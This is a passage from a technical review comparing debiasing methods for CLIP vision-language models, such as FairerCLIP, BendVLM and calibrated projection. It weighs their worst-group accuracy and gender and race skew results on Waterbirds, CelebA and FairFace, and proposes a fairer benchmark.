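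ImageNet accuracy can even rise for reasons unrelated to bias. Han and colleagues briefly retrain the encoder for each query, using a second CLIP model to score the candidate matches. This raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 68.3% to 70.4% when the second model was the larger ViT-L/14, but only to 68.7% when it was another ViT-B/16, so most of the gain came from the larger model.

Checking ImageNet accuracy can miss a large loss in worst-group performance, as results for adversarial prompt arrays show. Berg and colleagues proposed this method in 2022. They put learned vectors before each text query and trained them so that a second network could not guess a person's gender from the image–text similarities. In Hirota and colleagues' tests, this reduced gender skew for adjectives on FairFace from 0.229 to 0.123 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1.3 points. Gerych and colleagues ran the released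 ViT-B/16 version on CelebA's hair-color queries. Skew fell from 0.377 to 0.228, but worst-group AUC fell from 0.701 to 0.507, which means that for at least one gender the model ranked photographs by hair color barely better than chance.

More recent papers follow the same pattern. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) measures skew in the top 100 results and how often a search of Flickr photographs finds the right picture. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports MaxSkew for two CLIP encoders. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven earlier methods. Six cover zero-shot classification, seven cover image search, and only two cover both. It lists FairerCLIP only under classification, although Dehdashtian and colleagues also measured FairerCLIP's skew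 in searches.

### How FairerCLIP works

FairerCLIP leaves CLIP frozen and learns two functions, one for image embeddings and one for text embeddings. Their outputs, Z_I and Z_T, replace the embeddings in the zero-shot rule. With two classes, each output is a single number, so comparing cosine similarities means comparing signs.

Both functions are kernel functions, which compute an output from a new embedding's similarity to each training embedding. This lets them draw curved boundaries that a linear projection cannot. The method measures how much an output Z depends on an attribute S with

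Dep(Z, S) = Σ_j Σ_β Cov²(Z_j, β(S))

where Z_j is the j-th output and β runs over a set of functions of the attribute. In plain words, the measure is large when knowing someone's attribute helps to predict whether the output is above or below its average. If the attribute has only two values, the measure is proportional to the squared difference between the two groups' average outputs, so halving that difference cuts the measure to a quarter.

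Dehdashtian and colleagues state that a value of zero means full independence. That claim is too strong for a two-valued attribute, because men and women could have the same average output but different spreads. A classifier could then still label more women than men blond.

Training maximises a sum of five terms, in which Y is the class:

J = Dep(Z_I, Y) + Dep(Z_T, Y) − τ_I Dep(Z_I, S) − τ_T Dep(Z_T, S) + τ_z Dep(Z_I, Z_T)

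The first two terms keep information about the class in the image and text outputs. The next two, weighted by τ_I and τ_T, remove information about the attribute. The last term keeps the image and text outputs aligned, since the classifier has to compare them. A constraint on the outputs' variance stops the functions from raising J by making every output larger.

No formula gives the best pair of functions directly, but each function has an exact solution when the other is fixed. Training therefore alternates:

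1. Use CLIP's zero-shot predictions as the attribute labels, and as the class labels too if no true ones are available.
2. Hold the image outputs fixed and solve for the text function. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves exactly.
3. Hold the text outputs fixed and solve for the image function in the same way.
4. If the class labels are guesses, reclassify the training images with the new outputs.
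5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

The guessed attributes stay fixed across rounds because each round removes the information needed to predict them. With ViT-L/14, training took 32 seconds on Waterbirds, compared with about 20 minutes for the contrastive adapter, and 222 seconds on CelebA, compared with nearly six hours.

### FairerCLIP on both kinds of test

The table gives worst-group and then average accuracy in per cent, all from Dehdashtian and colleagues.

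| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairerCLIP, class labels | 86.0 / 92.2 | 75.4 / 84.3 | 85.2 / 87.8 | 81.5 / 85.0 |
| Contrastive adapter, class labels | 85.3 / 94.5 | 82.5 / 88.2 | 83.9 / 90.4 | 88.4 / 90.8 |
| FairerCLIP, no class labels | 78.1 / 85.1 | 74.8 / 81.4 | 86.1 / 88.0 | 80.4 / 84.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 68.8 / 84.5 | 74.0 / 78.7 | 76.1 / 86.2 | 82.2 / 84.4 |

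With ViT-L/14, FairerCLIP's lead over the contrastive adapter is no larger than the variation between runs. With ResNet-50, FairerCLIP is about seven points behind on both datasets. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this gap to ResNet-50's embeddings containing less information about the class. But the adapter uses the same embeddings, so they must contain enough information to reach the adapter's accuracy.

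FairerCLIP's advantage over calibrated projection is largest with ViT-L/14, at about ten points on each dataset without class labels. With the ResNet-50, FairerCLIP is slightly ahead on Waterbirds and slightly behind on CelebA. Although training without labels uses only unlabelled images, Dehdashtian and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose τ, τ_z and the size of the kernel approximation.

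In their CelebA ablations, removing the independence terms lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 72.2% when training used class labels, and from 86.1% to 75.0% when it did not. Removing the alignment term made almost no difference with class labels but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points without them. Keeping CLIP's initial class predictions, rather than updating them, lowered it by five points.

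FairerCLIP also worked fairly well with less training data. With a quarter of CelebA's training images, it reached 83.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.7% with the full set. On Waterbirds, it reached 65.3% with 5% of the training set (about 240 images).

FairerCLIP has the best scores in the paper on the social-bias tests. For high cheekbones, its equal opportunity difference was 0.02 points with the ResNet-50 and 0.005 with ViT-L/14, at average accuracies of 83.4% and 83.8%. The contrastive adapter's differences were 1.0 and 6.3 points. FairerCLIP's values are so small partly by luck, since one changed prediction about a man with high cheekbones would move the score by more than 0.005 points. They are evidence that its difference is small, but not that it is a thousand times smaller than the adapter's.

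On FairFace, FairerCLIP's MaxSkew@1000 for gender was 0.097 with ViT-B/32 and 0.099 with ViT-L/14, so the more common gender filled about 552 of the top 1,000 places. Calibrated projection scored 0.102 and 0.200. For race, FairerCLIP scored 0.408 and 0.428, and calibrated projection scored 0.638 and 0.461. FairerCLIP had 86,744 FairFace images to learn from, while calibrated projection used only text. On the Chicago Face Database, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 21.8 points for FairerCLIP and 53.7 points for the contrastive adapter.

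These results come from versions of FairerCLIP trained separately for each task, so they show that the method can do well on both kinds of test, but not that a single edited model can. Hirota and colleagues wanted to include FairerCLIP in their comparison but report that they could not reproduce it from the published details.

### When independence lowers worst-group accuracy

A classifier whose predictions are independent of gender labels the same share of men and women blond. If blond hair is more common in one gender, it must make errors to do this. The counts below are invented but close to the proportions in CelebA's training set, with 240 of 1,000 women and 20 of 1,000 men blond. The classifier in the last two columns recognises hair colour perfectly but has to label equal numbers of women and men blond.

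| Group | People | Labelled blond if always right | Labelled blond at equal rates | Accuracy at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 240 | 240 | 197 | 82.1% |
| Other women | 760 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Blond men | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Other men | 980 | 0 | 177 | 81.9% |

To equalise the rates, the classifier has to miss 43 blond women and call 177 other men blond. No other choice gives a higher worst-group accuracy. In general, if the class makes up a share p_w of the women and p_m of the men, independent predictions limit worst-group accuracy to

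1 / (1 + |p_w − p_m|)

In CelebA's test set, 20.2% of the women and 2.3% of the men are blond, so a classifier whose predictions are independent of gender can reach a worst-group accuracy of at most 84.8%. FairerCLIP scores 86.1% with ViT-L/14 and no class labels, so its predictions must still depend on gender. To reach that score, it must label at least 17.4% of the women and at most 15.9% of the men as blond.

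Partial independence can still help. Suppose a classifier finds 230 of the 240 blond women but only 4 of the 20 blond men, because it treats a male face as evidence against blond hair. Pushing the two rates closer together weakens that shortcut, so the classifier recognises more of the blond men. Once the shortcut is gone, pushing further causes errors like those in the table. This would explain why FairerCLIP's worst-group accuracy rises and then falls as the weight on independence grows.

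The two aims agree when the class is equally common in both groups. In the Waterbirds test set, half of each class appears on each background, so a perfect classifier would predict "waterbird" equally often on land and water. In the training set, however, waterbirds make up 85% of the pictures with water backgrounds and 1.6% of those with land. A classifier that predicted "waterbird" at exactly the same rate on both backgrounds could reach at most 54% worst-group accuracy on these training images.

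Requiring independence only within each class avoids the conflict, because a perfect classifier meets that requirement. Balancing the groups before applying the penalty would have a similar effect.

### BendVLM

Gerych and colleagues built this idea into BendVLM, which aims to make a text query equally similar to the relevant images of each gender. It edits each query separately, in two steps:

1. A language model writes gendered versions of the query, such as "a picture of a male nurse". BendVLM projects out the directions from the original query to these versions, together with general gender directions.
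2. It finds the 100 reference images of each gender that best match the query, and moves the query until it is equally similar, on average, to both sets.

The second step requires reference images with gender labels. Gerych and colleagues derive its solution with Lagrange multipliers, but for two genders it is another projection, which removes the query's component along the difference between the average male and average female image embeddings. This direction may be more accurate because it comes from images instead of text.

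Their ablation separates the effects of the two steps on hair-color queries:

| Version | ViT-B/16, worst-group AUC | ViT-B/16, MaxSkew | ViT-L/14, worst-group AUC | ViT-L/14, MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 0.701 | 0.377 | 0.761 | 0.307 |
| Text step only | 0.772 | 0.299 | 0.796 | 0.308 |
| Image step only | 0.700 | 0.256 | 0.754 | 0.204 |
| Both | 0.772 | 0.191 | 0.802 | 0.132 |

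The text step produces almost all of the AUC gain, while the image step does more to reduce skew. A good result on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the other, even within a single method.

Wu and Cai tested BendVLM on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, which Gerych and colleagues had not done. BendVLM raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 64.3%, while calibrated projection reached 68.8%. On CelebA, BendVLM lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 70.9% and average accuracy from 87.6% to 84.2%.

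The CelebA result is consistent with the higher AUC because AUC tests one prompt at a time, while accuracy also depends on how the two prompts' scores compare. BendVLM edits each prompt separately, so it can improve each prompt's ranking of the images and still shift one prompt's scores relative to the other's.

The choice of reference images could also lower BendVLM's accuracy on Waterbirds. Wu and Cai do not describe how they chose these images. If they took them from the training set and kept the original 100 per background, the land images matched to "waterbird" would include at least 44 landbirds, because the set has only 56 waterbirds on land. The second step would then make the waterbird prompt too similar to landbirds.

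### Methods without a Waterbirds result

Several other well-known methods appear to have no published Waterbirds result:

- CLIP-clip measures how much each dimension of the image embedding reveals about gender, one dimension at a time, and deletes the most revealing ones from both image and text embeddings.
- SFID, from *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024), uses a random forest to find the revealing dimensions, which takes their interactions into account. It replaces their values with ambiguous ones instead of deleting them, so the embedding keeps its length.
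- Additive residuals, a method known as DeAR, trains a layer to predict the part of an image embedding that reveals the attribute, then subtracts it. Hirota and colleagues could not reproduce this method either.
- The closed-form method of Lian and colleagues removes most of the difference between prompts such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" from both text and image embeddings.

Adversarial prompt arrays, SANER, and the joint method of Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli also lack a worst-group accuracy result. Of all these methods, only prompt arrays have a comparable result on CelebA, an AUC of 0.507.

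CLIP-clip's results depend on the images used to choose the dimensions. Zhang and colleagues found that, with ViT-B/32 and dimensions chosen on FairFace, it cut gender skew on FairFace from 0.138 to 0.107 but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.8 points. With dimensions chosen on UTKFace, skew on FairFace rose to 0.253.

Lian and colleagues prove a limit on the damage their edit can do, but the limit is too loose to protect the worst group. If ℓ_I and ℓ_T are one minus the cosine similarity between the original and edited image and text embeddings, the similarity between an image and a prompt can change by at most

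√(2ℓ_I) + √(2ℓ_T)

If the part of each embedding that reveals gender has length 0.1, removing it completely makes both ℓ values 0.005, so the limit is 0.20. CLIP's scores for two classes can differ by as little as 0.02, so many predictions could change without violating the guarantee.

### Calibrated projection as a baseline

Papers on social bias often use Chuang and colleagues' projection as a baseline, but they don't all use the same version. Zhang and colleagues describe it as calibrated, while Hirota and colleagues give the formula for the plain projection. Han and colleagues report the same gender and age results for this baseline as Zhang and colleagues, to the last digit, so the two sets of results count as one experiment.

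Han and colleagues also report that their method cut ViT-L/14's gender skew on UTKFace from 0.185 to 0.055, but these figures need checking. In Zhang and colleagues' table, 0.185 is this encoder's baseline on FairFace, and its UTKFace baseline is 0.066. If 0.055 is a UTKFace score, the real improvement is only 0.011.

Zhang and colleagues tested calibrated projection with four encoders on three datasets. MaxSkew rose in 9 of the 24 combinations of encoder, dataset and attribute (gender or age). The table shows their results for the two larger encoders.

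| Attribute and dataset | ViT-L/14, before → after | ViT-H/14, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, FairFace | 0.185 → 0.191 | 0.193 → 0.172 |
| Gender, UTKFace | 0.066 → 0.113 | 0.127 → 0.110 |
| Gender, FACET | 0.487 → 0.477 | 0.483 → 0.456 |
| Age, FairFace | 0.672 → 0.564 | 0.569 → 0.564 |
| Age, UTKFace | 0.619 → 0.433 | 0.498 → 0.452 |
| Age, FACET | 0.749 → 0.727 | 0.764 → 0.790 |

The projection reduced age skew on FairFace and UTKFace with both these encoders but increased it with the two smaller ones. It reduced gender skew on UTKFace only with ViT-H/14.

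The effect also depends on the type of query. With ViT-B/16 on FairFace, Hirota and colleagues found that plain projection reduced gender skew for adjectives (from 0.229 to 0.154) and activities (from 0.195 to 0.150) but increased it for occupations (from 0.337 to 0.374). On PATA, skew for the same occupations fell from 0.187 to 0.136. The top 1,000 results cover 20% of PATA but only 9% of Hirota and colleagues' FairFace images, so skew scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

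Results for race are also mixed. Plain projection raised racial skew for occupations on FairFace from 0.574 to 0.753 but lowered it for adjectives from 0.622 to 0.569. Gerych and colleagues used negative words as queries and found that calibrated projection raised racial skew on UTKFace, from 0.451 to 0.526 with ViT-B/16 and from 0.437 to 0.560 with ViT-L/14. It lowered skew slightly on FairFace with both models.

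Han and colleagues also found that MaxSkew on UTKFace rose from 0.575 to 0.604 for ViT-B/16 but fell from 0.698 to 0.317 for ViT-B/32. The ABLE score listed for ViT-B/32 implies a MaxSkew of about 0.53 instead of 0.317, but that score is identical to the one for ViT-B/16 and may be a copying error.

These papers also differ on when to apply the projection. Zhang and colleagues applied it to every prompt, which caused the three-point loss on ImageNet. Hirota and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet test because "a photo of a car" does not mention a person. A system that skipped such prompts would avoid the loss.

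### A fair two-way test

A fair comparison would apply each method once, with fixed settings, and use the same edited model for every measurement. Otherwise, a method could score best on worst-group accuracy with one weight on independence and best on skew with another. All methods would also start from the same CLIP weights, image preprocessing and class prompts, and have the same labels for training and for choosing settings.

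CelebA's hair-color task is a natural place to start because it has both class and gender labels. Reporting accuracy for all four combinations of hair color and gender would give worst-group accuracy and equal opportunity difference from the same predictions. A search for blond people could use the same embeddings, with skew measured against the gender shares among blond people in the collection. A perfect search would then have zero skew, as long as it returned no more images than there are blond people.

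The edited model could then run the FairFace queries without further tuning, with the same number of results and the same reference shares for every method. Waterbirds would need a separate edit because its spurious feature is the background, but the rule for choosing settings could stay the same. Testing several encoders and repeating each run would show whether a method's lead is larger than the variation across encoders and runs. The baselines should include calibrated projection, with its prompts published, and last-layer retraining with true group labels, which shows how accurate a classifier on the frozen embeddings can be.
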